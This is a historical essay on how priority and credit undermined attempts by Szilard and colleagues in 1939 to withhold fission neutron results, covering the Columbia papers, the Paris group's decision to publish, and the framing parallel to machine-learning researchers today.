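# Scientific priority and credit as obstacles to voluntary publication restraint: the fission physicists of 1939–1940 and machine-learning researchers today

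## How scientists established priority, and what was at stake in early 1939

Scientific priority is recognition as the first to make a discovery. Scientists settle it by a date that others accept, usually one printed with a paper. Priority and authorship bring credit in the form of citations, prizes, jobs, funding and reputation. The wish for credit and the custom of open publication are usually compatible, because publishing quickly is the surest way to be recognized as first. They conflict when an author believes that publishing a finished result could do harm. Withholding means keeping a result unpublished for that reason, and it lets anyone who reaches the same result without that concern publish first.

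In 1939 and 1940, a few physicists in the United States asked colleagues there and in Britain, France and Denmark not to publish results on whether the splitting of uranium nuclei could sustain itself. Two German chemists had just discovered that the uranium nucleus can split, and the physicists, most of them émigrés from central Europe, feared a German atomic bomb. Colleagues who agreed stood to lose recognition, research money, career standing and in some cases patents. Machine-learning researchers who think a method is too dangerous to describe in full now face a similar choice.

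### Why being first matters

In 1957 the American sociologist Robert Merton asked why scientists, even modest ones, fight so hard over who was first. His paper "Priorities in Scientific Discovery" attributed these fights mainly to the norms of science and only in small part to vanity. In Merton's account, the goal of science is the "extension of certified knowledge", and a discovery serves that goal only once other people can test it and build on it. The profession therefore expects discoverers to share what they find. Under this norm, which Merton called communism, a published result belongs to everyone, so a chemist cannot charge colleagues for using a published reaction. In return, the discoverer gets recognition. *The reward system of science*, a later discussion of Merton's framework, quotes his description of an "elaborate system for allocating rewards" to scientists who live up to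 these norms.

Because scientists are rewarded for originality, someone who reports the same result a month later gets much less credit, even if the work was independent. Merton also noticed that bystanders with nothing to gain often joined priority disputes and argued them as questions of justice. The bargain Merton described leaves out patents, which mattered a good deal in 1939 and sometimes let a discoverer keep partial ownership of a result.

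Many journals print with each paper the date the editor received it. This received date dates an author's claim from before printing, which may take weeks or months. It is also harder to dispute than a date in a laboratory notebook, because the editor has no reason to alter it. But it becomes public only when the paper does. Until then, rivals have no way of knowing that the claim exists and can make their own in good faith.

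Physicists of the 1930s therefore wanted early printing as well as an early date. In Britain they used the "Letters to the editor" column of the weekly journal *Nature*, a habit that Baldwin, in *'Keeping in the race'* (2013), traces to Ernest Rutherford, the leading experimenter on the atomic nucleus. According to Physics Today's *Nature and physics*, Rutherford learned that Marie and Pierre Curie were working on the same problem as he was and would publish first. To avoid being beaten into print again, he began sending the column frequent short reports, and others copied him. His student James Chadwick used it in 1932 to announce the neutron. The physicist Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch, two Austrian refugees in Scandinavia, also seem to have sent their explanation of fission to *Nature* for its speed. Physics Today's *Rutherford, Bohr, and the rise of Nature* cites Ruth Lewin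 Sime's biography of Meitner for the view that this was their main reason.

American physicists published in the *Physical Review*. Early in 1939, members of Ernest Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley wrote and wired its editor, John Tate, to ask for rapid publication, by which they meant about two weeks (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, *Nuclear Fission*, 1986).

### Fission and the number of neutrons

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, chemists in Berlin, bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium among the products. A uranium nucleus has 92 protons and a barium nucleus has 56. Earlier experiments had seemed to move heavy elements by only a place or two in the periodic table, so the result looked absurd, and Hahn and Strassmann said in their paper that a series of coincidences might have misled them.

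Hahn had written first to Meitner, his collaborator of thirty years, who had escaped from Germany that July. She and Frisch worked out the explanation over Christmas in a small Swedish town. They pictured the nucleus as a drop of liquid held together by surface tension. Frisch calculated that the repulsion between protons weakens this tension and cancels it at around 100 protons. Uranium is close to that limit, so the small push from one absorbed neutron can stretch the drop until it breaks at the waist. Meitner calculated that the two fragments together weigh slightly less than the original nucleus, and that the missing mass corresponds to about 200 million electron volts. This matched Frisch's figure for the energy with which the fragments fly apart. By comparison, the most energetic chemical reactions release a few electron volts.

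That energy was large for a single nucleus, but the experimenter had to supply the neutron for each fission, and making enough neutrons took more energy than the fissions released. That balance would change if fission itself released neutrons. Physicists had reason to expect this, because heavy nuclei have more neutrons per proton than mid-sized nuclei need. These secondary neutrons could split further nuclei, whose neutrons could split more, in a chain reaction.

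Whether the chain grows or dies out depends on a simple product. Let ν be the average number of neutrons that each fission releases, and p the chance that any one of them causes another fission. (The rest escape through the surface, or disappear into impurities or into uranium nuclei that absorb them without splitting.) Each fission then leads on average to

k = ν × p

further fissions, and after n generations a single fission has become kⁿ. If k is below 1 the reaction fades. If k is exactly 1 it runs steadily, as in a power reactor, and above 1 it grows. With k = 2, the eightieth generation alone would contain about 10²⁴ fissions, roughly the number of nuclei in half a kilogram of uranium.

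Let ν be the average number of neutrons released per fission and p the fraction of neutrons that cause another fission. Since p can never exceed 1, a chain reaction could not grow if ν were 1 or less. That spring, in the first two estimates, a group in New York put ν at about 2 and a group in Paris put it at about 3.5. If ν is 2, half of the neutrons must cause another fission just to keep the reaction going, which is hard to achieve; if it is 3.5, fewer than a third must. The true value is about 2.5. Whether uranium could yield power or a bomb therefore depended at first on a number that few laboratories could measure and that every nuclear physicist wanted to know.

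Even a favourable number would not have meant a bomb soon. In February Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist whose Copenhagen institute employed Frisch, concluded that slow neutrons split only the light isotope uranium-235, which makes up 0.7 percent of the natural metal. In April he told colleagues at Princeton that separating enough uranium-235 for a bomb would take "the entire efforts of a country".

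### How the news crossed the Atlantic

Frisch told Bohr about the idea on 3 January 1939, according to a letter Frisch wrote that day. In 1967, in Frisch and Wheeler's *The Discovery of Fission*, he instead remembered catching Bohr just as Bohr was leaving for the United States. The historian Roger Stuewer found the letter among Meitner's papers and used such correspondence to reconstruct the following month in *Bringing the news of fission to America* (Stuewer, 1985). Bohr and Frisch went over the argument for several days. On the morning of 7 January, at Copenhagen station, Frisch handed Bohr two typed pages of a draft for *Nature*. Bohr promised to say nothing in America until he heard from Frisch that the note was in press.

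Bohr left believing that Frisch would send the note at once. Frisch had meanwhile talked to George Placzek, a physicist whose doubts about the whole idea pushed Frisch to test it. He put uranium in an ionization chamber, which turns the passage of a charged particle into an electrical pulse, and on 13 January he saw the very large pulses that flying fragments should produce. He held the joint note for another three days while he wrote up the experiment, finished both papers on the evening of 16 January, and took them to the airmail box at about five the next morning.

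Bohr's ship docked in New York that same day, 16 January. During the crossing he had gone through the theory with his travelling companion, the Belgian physicist Léon Rosenfeld, but had forgotten to mention the promise. Rosenfeld took the train to Princeton with John Wheeler, a young physicist who ran the department's Monday journal club there. Wheeler asked whether he had anything to report, and Rosenfeld told the club everything. Isidor Rabi heard the talk and took the news to Columbia University.

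Bohr was dismayed. By 20 January he had drafted his own note on the theory. He posted it to Frisch and asked him to forward it to *Nature* only if Hahn's article was out and Frisch and Meitner had submitted theirs. He had heard nothing by 24 January, so he wrote again. Frisch had waited until 22 January to write, partly because he was exhausted and partly because he thought the experiment was "just additional evidence of a discovery already made". He later told Bohr that sending a cable would have felt immodest. His letter did not arrive until 2 February.

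By then the discovery could no longer be kept quiet, because Hahn and Strassmann's paper had reached Princeton on 20 January and anyone who read it could start work. A Columbia group detected the electrical pulses produced by fission on 25 January. The next day Bohr and Enrico Fermi, the Italian physicist who had just moved to Columbia, announced fission at a Washington conference on low temperatures. Wheeler recalled that Bohr hesitated even that afternoon, until someone handed him the German journal, but Bohr's letter shows that he had seen it six days earlier. Groups at Johns Hopkins University and the Carnegie Institution confirmed fission on 28 January, and Luis Alvarez at Berkeley, who had read about it in a newspaper, did so on 31 January. The Carnegie physicists showed Bohr and Fermi their pulses in a midnight demonstration. Bohr did not yet know that Frisch had done the experiment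 fifteen days before.

Bohr could still insist that Meitner and Frisch be credited with the idea. He told everyone at the conference, "most energetically" in his own words, that no public account could legitimately appear without naming them. The conference report, which went to the journal *Science* on 1 February, credited them. When Bohr learned from a remark in a letter from his son Hans that Frisch's experiment had worked, he telephoned Washington and New York and got a fair statement into a news agency's circular of 30 January. He could not stop the mistakes in the newspapers, and told Frisch that they were "without any importance for the judgment of the scientific world". On 7 February he set out the history again in a letter to the *Physical Review*.

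*Nature* published the joint note only on 11 February and Frisch's experiment on 18 February, twenty-six and thirty-three days after submission. Hahn and Strassmann's paper had appeared in the German journal after fifteen. Frisch later thought that he and Meitner had perhaps failed to stress to the editor how urgent the papers were. They kept their priority despite the delay, helped by a submission date that preceded every American experiment. Stuewer credits Bohr with protecting that priority, but few authors awaiting publication have a Nobel laureate who has read the draft and will telephone reporters about it. Secure priority also did not bring full credit, since Hahn alone received the 1944 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the discovery of fission.

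### Szilard's reason for silence

Bohr's promise to Frisch was ordinary scientific secrecy. Scientists had practised it for centuries, as Weart explains in *Scientists with a secret*, a 1976 history of the attempt to keep fission research quiet. They hold a result back until they are ready to publish, so that it does not spread in garbled form and nobody can use a hint to beat them to the next result.

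Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in New York without a job in 1939, had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions since 1933 and had already assigned a patent on the idea to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. On 25 January he wrote to the banker Lewis Strauss about "a very sensational new development" (quoted in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear Fission*). He doubted that nuclear power would be profitable, but he thought fission might produce radioactive materials for medicine and, unfortunately, atomic bombs. He reasoned that if each fission released more than one neutron, a chain reaction might follow and then a bomb, and that German physicists could read the same journals as everyone else.

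Szilard was not quite alone in wanting secrecy. John Dunning, of the Columbia group that had seen the pulses, wrote in his notebook on 27 January that they had agreed to keep the result "rigorously quiet" because of what atomic energy might mean internationally. Newspapers were reporting the Columbia work by 30 January. Badash and colleagues think the agreement was certain to fail, since several groups were bound to find the same thing and self-censorship works only if all of them take part.

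When Szilard raised the matter with him, Fermi answered "Nuts!" He thought it unlikely that fission would release enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard later said that both men had wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. Settling the question required counting the neutrons, and Szilard wanted to keep the count out of print if it was high.

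Late in January a secretary at Columbia mistakenly opened a telegram for Placzek from Hans Halban, a physicist in Paris. Halban wrote that the experiments of Frédéric Joliot, who headed his group, were secret. Szilard took this for ordinary secrecy and guessed that Joliot was working on fission. He was right about the work, but Weart shows that the telegram can hardly have referred to it, because Joliot had not begun his fission experiments when Placzek left Paris. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot that steps might be needed to stop publication on fission.

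Frisch and Meitner had needed their friends to keep quiet for a few weeks, until they could publish under their own names at a time that suited them. Szilard wanted physicists to withhold finished papers with no fixed end date, and his plan depended on the cooperation of every capable laboratory, including some he had never approached. If any laboratory published, physicists who had kept quiet would appear to have come second. In 1935 he had suggested to the Oxford physicist F. A. Lindemann that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves, which would have let colleagues keep using the work. But neither that plan nor the letter to Joliot, as Weart describes them, included any way of recording who had been first.

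## The Columbia papers held at the Physical Review in spring 1939

In March 1939, physicists at Columbia University sent the *Physical Review* two short papers, both reporting that uranium releases neutrons when it splits. They then asked the journal to wait before printing them. This gave them a way to record who had been first while the papers were held. By the end of the month, Szilard and his friends had turned this improvised delay into a proposal for laboratories in four countries.

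### Two measurements

Szilard needed radium as a source of neutrons but had none, so he borrowed $2,000 from the inventor Benjamin Liebowitz and rented a gram. Columbia let him work there for three months as a guest. On 3 March he and Walter Zinn, a physicist who had built a suitable detector, looked for secondary neutrons.

An experimenter has to fire a great many neutrons at uranium to cause a few fissions, and must then distinguish the few neutrons released by fission from those that were fired. Szilard and Zinn told them apart by speed. Gamma rays from radium knocked neutrons out of a block of beryllium, and paraffin wax slowed these down. Neutrons from fission would come out fast, and only fast neutrons could set off the helium-filled detector. For comparison, they covered the uranium with cadmium, which absorbs slow neutrons and so prevents most of the fissions.

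Szilard and Zinn (1939), in *Instantaneous Emission of Fast Neutrons in the Interaction of Slow Neutrons with Uranium*, reported about 50 pulses a minute with the uranium exposed and 5 with it covered. They attributed the difference of 45 to neutrons from fission. To estimate how many fissions had produced these neutrons, they replaced the detector with a chamber lined with uranium oxide and counted about 45 fissions a minute from a surface layer weighing 0.13 grams. At the same rate, the 2,300 grams of oxide used in the experiment would have produced about 800,000 fissions a minute. After allowing for the small share of neutrons that the detector could catch, they estimated about two neutrons per fission.

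They called this a rough estimate and treated only the order of magnitude, one neutron per fission, as established. That left open whether a chain reaction could grow.

Fermi, working with Herbert Anderson and H. B. Hanstein, found the neutrons by a different method. By Szilard's account, their experiment went badly at first because their source gave off fast neutrons, and improved when they borrowed Szilard's. Szilard and Zinn thanked the other three for sharing their results before publication. Physicists within one department were therefore already exchanging unpublished results, as Szilard wanted laboratories in different countries to do. This was easier within the department because both papers were going to the same journal at the same time, so neither group could scoop the other.

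Szilard and Zinn discussed a possible chain reaction in a draft of the letter dated 13 March 1939, but the printed version does not mention one. They may have cut the passage as a precaution or in ordinary editing, but either way they left it to others to raise the possibility in print.

### Fermi's objection and his vote

German troops occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia on 15 March, as the two groups were finishing their papers. The groups sent them to the journal the next day. Szilard recalled in his "Reminiscences", printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, that the authors asked for a short delay while they decided whether to publish. That weekend he and Edward Teller, another Hungarian physicist, met Fermi in Washington and argued for an indefinite delay.

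Fermi disliked the idea of withholding papers because, as Weart reports, he held that publication was basic to scientific morality. He also thought the danger small. When Rabi had pressed him that winter on what he meant by a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction, Fermi had said ten percent. Rabi answered that ten percent is not remote if one may die of it. Byers (2002), in *Fermi and Szilard*, writes that Fermi came to believe a bomb was workable about two years after this dispute. She also quotes Szilard's recollection that the two men rarely disagreed about science but constantly disagreed about "principles of action in the face of the approaching war".

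The principle had practical value, because anyone who reads a published result can correct it. The Columbia group soon needed such a correction. In the following months Fermi, Szilard and Anderson came to believe that a mixture of uranium and water would sustain a chain reaction. Placzek, who was visiting, told them they were wrong. The water was absorbing too many neutrons, and if they used less of it the uranium would absorb more. Szilard accepted this and gave up on water. Placzek might well have caught the mistake under Szilard's scheme too, since he was the sort of colleague who would have received the manuscripts. But anyone drawing up a private list of readers has to guess in advance who will spot an error.

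Fermi gave way anyway, saying that "after all this is a democracy" and that he would abide by the majority's wish. He went back to New York to advise George Pegram, the head of the physics department, to have the papers held indefinitely.

Szilard and Teller made up the majority. Teller did not work at Columbia and had written neither paper. According to Rabi, everyone else in the Columbia group opposed withholding, so a vote among the five authors would probably have rejected it. Fermi had agreed to risk his own priority, and that of two younger co-authors, for a policy he thought wrong. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official American history of the bomb project, lists him among the foreign-born physicists behind the early efforts to restrict publication, though he went along with those efforts without ever arguing for them.

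### The French letter

Before the three left Washington, they learned that Joliot, Halban and Lew Kowarski had published a letter in the 18 March issue of *Nature*. The French team had also found neutrons from fission and pointed out that a chain reaction might follow.

Fermi now wanted to publish everything, because he saw no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, saying that the French had taken only the first step and had not given the number of neutrons per fission. He argued that if the Columbia physicists kept withholding their results, Joliot "would have to come around", since they would know his results without his knowing theirs. Fermi did not change his mind, and they agreed to let Pegram decide.

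Szilard was right that the most important fact, the number of neutrons released per fission, was still unpublished. The first French letter showed that fission releases some neutrons, but the number could still have been too small for any chain reaction. Every nuclear physicist could see from the letter what to measure next, and the Paris group was already equipped to do it. The number stayed out of print for four more weeks, until Columbia published its estimate on 15 April. The French published a higher estimate on 22 April, and the value was still in dispute. A memorandum of 23 April 1939 among Szilard's papers described a value of about two as "almost certain", pending confirmation by further experiments.

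### The terms of Weisskopf's telegram

Pegram took more than two weeks to decide, and Szilard's friends used the time to appeal to Joliot. Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré physicist, knew Halban well, and on 31 March he sent him a telegram that he and Szilard had drafted. Copies survive in Joliot's correspondence with Szilard (1937–1955). Weisskopf began with a claim to priority, asking Halban to tell Joliot that "various physicists" had sent papers on the same subject to the *Physical Review* before the French letter appeared. He said that the authors had agreed to delay publication for the reasons in Szilard's letter of 2 February and that the papers were still on hold, and he asked whether Joliot would do the same.

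Weisskopf then proposed a general procedure:

1. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual.
2. The journals would delay printing until it was certain that there were "no harmful consequences" to fear.
3. In the meantime the authors would send manuscripts to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark.

Szilard's 1935 plan had already included the private circulation, but the journal's role was new. Publishing a paper normally fixes the date of a claim and announces the result at the same time. Under this procedure, the editor would fix the date immediately and the journal would publish the result later. According to Weart, the physicists sent the papers in to certify priority.

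On 28 March 1939 Madeline Mitchell, publications manager of the American Institute of Physics, wrote to Szilard that the letter he had written with Zinn, which had been scheduled for the journal's 1 April issue, would be printed on 15 April instead. If anyone had later accused Szilard and Zinn of copying a French measurement published in April, they could have used Mitchell's letter as outside evidence that the journal already had their results in March.

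The submission date established that Columbia's work was independent, but not that Columbia was the first to find the neutrons. The papers were sent on 16 March, and a French letter printed in London two days later must have left Paris before then.

It also left a good deal unprotected. Authors who withhold a result cannot publish later results that depend on it. Colleagues outside the four countries would have had no paper to cite, and would have credited whoever appeared in print. The held papers also could not help raise money in public, and showing results in private was less effective. In March Pegram arranged for Fermi, who had won the Nobel Prize a few months before, to explain the work to Navy officials, who asked to be kept informed but offered nothing. Szilard heard that Ross Gunn, a Navy adviser who had been at the meeting, telephoned a physicist in Washington afterwards to ask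 who Fermi was and whether he was a Fascist. The delay probably did not cause the shortage of money, because money remained scarce after the papers came out. In his notes for a memoir, *America 1938 through November 1940*, Szilard wrote that he had expected no trouble financing the work once he had seen the neutrons, and that he was quite mistaken.

Weisskopf's terms also did not settle who would judge that the danger had passed. Bohr, who was still in the United States, doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion, and doubted even more that physicists could keep an important result from military experts, but he agreed to help. He drafted a letter asking his colleagues in Copenhagen to cable him any results and wait for his reply before publishing, which would make him the judge for his own institute. He apparently did not send it at once. Laboratories without someone in Bohr's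 role would have had to ask Szilard's friends, who had no official standing, or decide for themselves.

### Support from Britain and from editors

Weisskopf cabled the British physicist Patrick Blackett on the same day. He described a "remote but not negligible" chance of grave misuse in Europe and asked whether *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the Royal Society* would cooperate. Eugene Wigner, a Hungarian physicist at Princeton, wrote to Paul Dirac in Cambridge and asked him to support Blackett. Wigner called the matter rather urgent and explained that American scientists were willing to hold their papers, but realized that doing so might hurt their interests if scientists in other countries published.

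Blackett and another leading British physicist, John Cockcroft, promptly promised their support, and Szilard's circle expected both journals to go along. The two men gave up little by promising. By Weart's account, only Paris and Columbia were then doing experiments of this kind, so British physicists had no neutron counts of their own to withhold. Their help with the journals was also limited, because Weisskopf had proposed that editors delay papers whose authors were willing to wait. An editor who agreed to that could still publish a paper if its author refused to wait. *Nature* published the second French letter three weeks later.

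In America, Szilard's group also brought in John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*. Nearly every important American physics paper passed through his office, so he would know if anyone else had started working on fission neutrons and could put them in touch with the group. This partly made up for the fact that rivals did not know about the held papers. Richard Roberts's group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington, which had found a few neutrons emerging some seconds after fission, promised to withhold its future papers. Maurice Goldhaber at the University of Illinois also joined.

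### Who loses when only one side is silent

Wigner's warning to Dirac contradicts what Szilard had told Fermi. Szilard thought that if one laboratory published and the other kept quiet, the one that published would be worse off, because the quiet laboratory could learn from its rival's papers without sharing its own results. Wigner thought the quiet laboratory would be worse off, because its rival would get the credit.

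Szilard's argument could persuade Joliot only if Joliot needed Columbia's results more than he needed to publish, and he did not need them much. He had a strong radioactive source, two able collaborators and the same question in mind. The French sent *Nature* their own estimate of the number of neutrons released per fission on 7 April, eight days before Columbia's appeared. Not knowing Columbia's figure does not seem to have slowed them, but it may have made their estimate less accurate. Their estimate was too high and Columbia's too low, so seeing the New York manuscripts might have made them more cautious.

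The same weakness would have shown up with other rivals. Losing Columbia's results would have most affected small laboratories without the equipment, but Szilard had little reason to worry about what they would publish. He needed silence from the few laboratories that could make the measurement themselves, and they did not need Columbia's results. Columbia's silence also would not have kept the number from German readers once Paris had printed it, because one-sided silence protects only results that the other side cannot reproduce.

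Weisskopf's telegram made a better case. He offered Joliot the American manuscripts and a secure priority date in return for waiting, so Joliot would have given up only public credit, and only for a time. But Joliot had to believe that everyone else would wait too. Columbia was not a convincing example, because its best-known physicist wanted to publish and the head of its department had not decided.

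### Pegram releases the papers

Szilard argued forcefully to Pegram for secrecy, but others at Columbia told Pegram that the attempt was futile and an undesirable break with scientific custom. In the first week of April, the Paris group declined to join. According to Weart, Pegram did not know how much support Szilard's friends had found elsewhere, and he concluded that secrecy was hopeless.

Szilard remembered another reason for Pegram's decision, which he said Pegram gave him later. Rabi had visited the University of Illinois, found that Goldhaber knew the Columbia results, and inferred that they had leaked and were no longer worth protecting. In fact Szilard had written to Goldhaber about them himself, and Goldhaber had promised to keep them secret. Goldhaber talked freely to Rabi because Rabi belonged to the Columbia group. Szilard concluded that Pegram had decided on a false premise.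 He was recalling this some twenty years afterwards, and the French refusal might have been enough on its own to decide the matter. But the mistake is easy to make when physicists share manuscripts privately without a list of readers that all of them can see, because they cannot tell whether a colleague who knows the results was told in confidence or heard through a leak.

Szilard also had to consider his own position at Columbia. Rabi had warned him that, as the only person there who wanted to withhold publication, he would find his situation difficult and eventually impossible. On 6 April, in the week of the decision, Pegram wrote to confirm that Szilard was a guest of the department until 1 June. The letter was friendly, and Pegram did not connect it with the dispute. Szilard, who was pressing hardest for silence, had no salary from Columbia and less than two months left in its laboratory,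 while Fermi was a professor and could be outvoted without risking his position.

Szilard cabled Joliot that the authors would now publish. The two papers appeared one after the other on 15 April, and the Szilard–Zinn letter carried its original date of 16 March. The delay had lasted one issue, or two weeks, too short to show what the authors would have lost from an indefinite delay.

The delay may have deprived the Columbia physicists of a citation, a small loss of credit. Szilard sent Joliot the Columbia results on 7 April, the day the French sent their second letter to *Nature*. Joliot replied on 19 April that it was unfortunately too late to add a reference to them, and promised to cite them in a general article. The French estimate came out a week after Columbia's without mentioning it. Printing the Columbia papers on 1 April might not have changed this, since mail took more than a week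 to cross the Atlantic.

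## The Paris group's decision to publish

In the first week of April 1939, Joliot, Halban and Kowarski turned down the proposal that Weisskopf had cabled from Princeton. Under the proposal, a journal would have dated their next results but held them unpublished until physicists elsewhere judged them safe to print. Each of the three men had something different to lose by accepting the proposal.

### Three names on every paper

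Joliot needed recognition least, since he and his wife, Irène Curie, had won the 1935 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for making stable elements radioactive, and he now ran two laboratories. But the couple had earlier lost two discoveries to others, having seen the effects of the neutron, and later of the positron, without recognizing the particles. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Spencer Weart’s Interview*, recorded in 2018, Weart describes Joliot dancing around the room when the couple found artificial radioactivity, because this time they were not too late.

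On 26 January 1939 Joliot demonstrated fission with a simple experiment, which showed that uranium nuclei split into radioactive fragments. Kowarski, who was watching, congratulated him on another first-rate discovery. Joliot replied that he was quite sure someone elsewhere had already made it, Kowarski recalled in a 1964 interview (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Lew Kowarski’s Interview*). He was right, as Frisch had detected the fragments thirteen days earlier.

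Halban, an Austrian who had worked on slow neutrons with Frisch in Copenhagen, had money and several well-known papers, while Kowarski had neither. Born in Russia and trained as a chemical engineer, Kowarski had spent years working mornings for a maker of gas pipes and afternoons in a laboratory, mostly without pay. His first research scholarship, at the age of thirty, was three-eighths of a full one. By the end of 1938 he had two-thirds of a scholarship. Joliot also paid him as a secretary, and people in the laboratory called him *la petite dactylo* (the little typist), though he was a very large man.

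Kowarski was also not yet a French citizen. According to Delime (2022), in *Les chercheurs français dans les projets Manhattan et Tube Alloys 1939-1945*, officials had postponed his application in December 1938 and had not acted on it since, whereas Halban's was approved in April. At the end of that month, Joliot, Irène Curie and the physicist Jean Perrin wrote to the minister of justice on Kowarski's behalf. By then he had published two letters in *Nature* with Joliot, a Nobel laureate, which presumably made him easier to recommend.

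Kowarski joined the team partly because Halban went on holiday. Joliot wanted to know whether fission released neutrons and had asked Halban, who knew the techniques, to help. While Halban was away skiing, Kowarski discussed the problem with Joliot and came up with a different method. By Kowarski's own account, Joliot then felt that he could not leave him out. Weart tells a less flattering version, also originally from Kowarski, in which Joliot remarked that the work could make Kowarski's name and asked whether they wanted that. Halban replied that Kowarski was good enough. In both versions, the senior men knew that a share in the work was valuable.

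When Halban came back at the start of February, the three agreed to run both experiments, pool the results and sign everything jointly, even if only one experiment worked. Halban described the arrangement in 1957 to the Patent Compensation Board, an American body that heard inventors' claims for payment. He said they had been working twelve to fourteen hours a day and could not tell who had contributed what, so they made a "conspiracy agreement" to stop attributing ideas to individuals, because such credit might one day make somebody jealous.

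Delime finds that none of the three broke the agreement, and all the publications from their joint work carry three names. But in private they still kept track of who deserved credit. Kowarski said in 1969 that Halban had considered himself the most important member and Kowarski a clumsy assistant. In May 1939 Halban published a paper with the physicist Felix Adler on using cadmium to control a chain reaction, and Kowarski took it as an attempt to look independent of the team.

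Because the three signed their papers jointly, none of them could gain by publishing before the other two, but rivals outside Paris could still publish first. Joint signature also tied Kowarski's prospects to Joliot's decisions about publication, at a time when his status had "changed completely", as he said in the second part of the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History interview. The three used to joke about whether they would win the physics or the chemistry Nobel first. Somebody would suggest the peace prize, because war would become impossible, and they would all agree that Kowarski, who wrote most of the papers, would get a Pulitzer before any of those.

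### The letter that went by air

Both experiments began on 19 February. Halban put a neutron source in the middle of a tank of dissolved uranium salt and placed strips of the metal dysprosium at various distances from it. Neutrons make dysprosium radioactive, so the activity of each strip showed how many neutrons had reached that point. He then repeated the measurement with a solution that contained no uranium. Far from the source, the number of neutrons fell off more slowly in the uranium solution, which meant that the uranium was adding neutrons.

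Kowarski's experiment sorted neutrons by energy, as Szilard and Zinn later did in New York. He wrapped a source of fairly slow neutrons in uranium salts and immersed it in a liquid containing sulfur. Only fast neutrons can turn sulfur into radioactive phosphorus, so if phosphorus appeared, the fast neutrons must have come from fission.

Halban's results arrived first, at the end of February. They showed that fission released neutrons but not how many, and the group wrote them up without waiting for a number. On 8 March Kowarski took the letter to Le Bourget, the airport outside Paris, to go to London by air. He explained in 1969 that they had imagined "far more numerous attempts in progress; so why not secure priority?" *Nature* printed the letter ten days later, on 18 March, whereas Meitner and Frisch had waited twenty-six days for theirs.

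The Paris group sent its letter eight days before the Columbia papers went to the *Physical Review*. Weart found that Columbia was the group's only competitor, though the French had imagined many.

This mistake affected what followed because two laboratories can agree to wait far more easily than twenty can. Joliot's only real rival was Fermi's laboratory in New York, where Szilard was already arguing for silence, so Joliot and Fermi might have settled the matter between themselves. But Joliot had no way of knowing that he had only one real rival, and the letters he had received from New York suggested otherwise.

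### How Szilard's warning read in Paris

The group had received Szilard's letter of 2 February about three weeks before Kowarski went to the airport. The letter, which survives in the correspondence between Joliot and Szilard, made little impression, and its wording shows why. Szilard began by saying that he was writing only because of the "remote possibility" that he would have to send a cable in some weeks, and he called the letter "merely a precaution". After explaining the danger of a chain reaction, he reported that physicists in New York had discussed keeping such results out of the journals but had reached no conclusion. He said he would cable if they took definite steps.

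In his letter, Szilard invited Joliot to share any results and promised to take his opinion seriously if Joliot thought that some matters should stay out of print, but did not ask him to hold anything back. Szilard also wrote that Fermi was in charge of experiments on this question at Columbia and would "perhaps be the first to give reliable results", news that would make a competitive physicist hurry.

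Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was trying to understand what happened in uranium fission, as he supposed every nuclear physics laboratory was. He asked Joliot to help another Italian refugee scientist but did not mention secrecy. The warning Joliot had received came from a physicist without a post, while Fermi, a Nobel laureate at the same university, seemed to be carrying on as usual. Weart thinks Joliot had every reason to expect Fermi to publish first if the French held back.

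Szilard had promised to send a cable only if the Americans agreed on something, and he had not sent one by the time the French letter appeared. Kowarski testified to the Patent Compensation Board in 1967 that the group had "considered that probably the whole idea was abandoned. We simply published." But the lack of a cable did not show that the Americans had dropped the idea, and Joliot could have written to ask but did not.

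Weisskopf's telegram arrived at the end of March addressed to Halban, which Kowarski thought disrespectful to Joliot, the head of the laboratory. According to Delime, Kowarski already resented that Halban had known of Hahn and Strassmann's discovery early in January and kept it to himself.

### Two cables and a letter

All three men signed the first reply, which went out around 5 April. They said that they had received Szilard's letter but not the cable it announced, and that the new proposal was "very reasonable" but came too late. The week before, they had learned that Science Service, an American news agency for science, had told the press about Roberts's work on 24 February.

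The delayed neutrons that Roberts's group had seen come from the radioactive fragments and are too few to sustain a chain reaction. The agency's writer, Robert Potter, had cautioned that they might not be enough. But he had put the possibility of an explosive chain reaction in his headline, and he quoted Fermi as saying that the possibility certainly existed.

Szilard answered the next day. He wrote that delayed neutrons were harmless and that Roberts's group had promised to cooperate. He asked whether the French would delay their papers as well, or whether they thought that everyone should publish everything. Joliot replied on 6 or 7 April, this time in his own name, that he had studied the question and that his opinion was "to publish now".

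Delime writes that Joliot left no documents showing how he experienced the episode, but Joliot did explain himself to Szilard in a letter of 19 April. He wrote that the question of postponing publication had put him in a very awkward position, because he was certainly one of the first to understand Szilard's reasons. But he noted that laboratories other than his own and those Szilard had managed to warn were also working on the problem, and that journals and newspapers in France and abroad had begun to explain clearly what fission might mean as a source of energy. He said these were the only reasons for the wording of his last cable. He accepted the idea of an agreement, but wrote that it would have to include every laboratory likely to take up the question to be effective.

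This letter deserves more weight than any later recollection, because the man who made the decision wrote it within two weeks. Its silence about credit is only weak evidence that credit played no part, since someone turning down an appeal to prevent a catastrophe is unlikely to admit that he wants to be first. Joliot's main reason, that a laboratory outside the agreement might publish, would also make sense whether or not he cared about credit, because such a publication would both reveal the secret and cost the French their priority.

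Joliot also had a more personal reason to dislike the American press coverage. On 16 March Science Service had put out a summary of the French letter that described the result as "comparable with, and a confirmation of" the February announcement from Washington. This was wrong, because Roberts had not seen the neutrons that fission itself releases. The French were first, but American readers of the summary would have thought they had come second.

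Weart thinks it very likely that the group saw this release before replying. The first cable supports him, since the French said in it that they had only just learned of the February release, which the March release cites by date. According to a caption in Weart's article, the French rejected the request after reading the mistake, which suggests that the mistake was the cause. The cable shows only that they used the press reports as proof that the news was out. They may have been annoyed about the credit, but they did not say so to Szilard.

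### What the group remembered later

The other reasons come mostly from memory. Weart assembled them in 1976 from Kowarski's 1967 patent testimony, a 1969 interview with Kowarski, and two histories published in 1961 and 1967.

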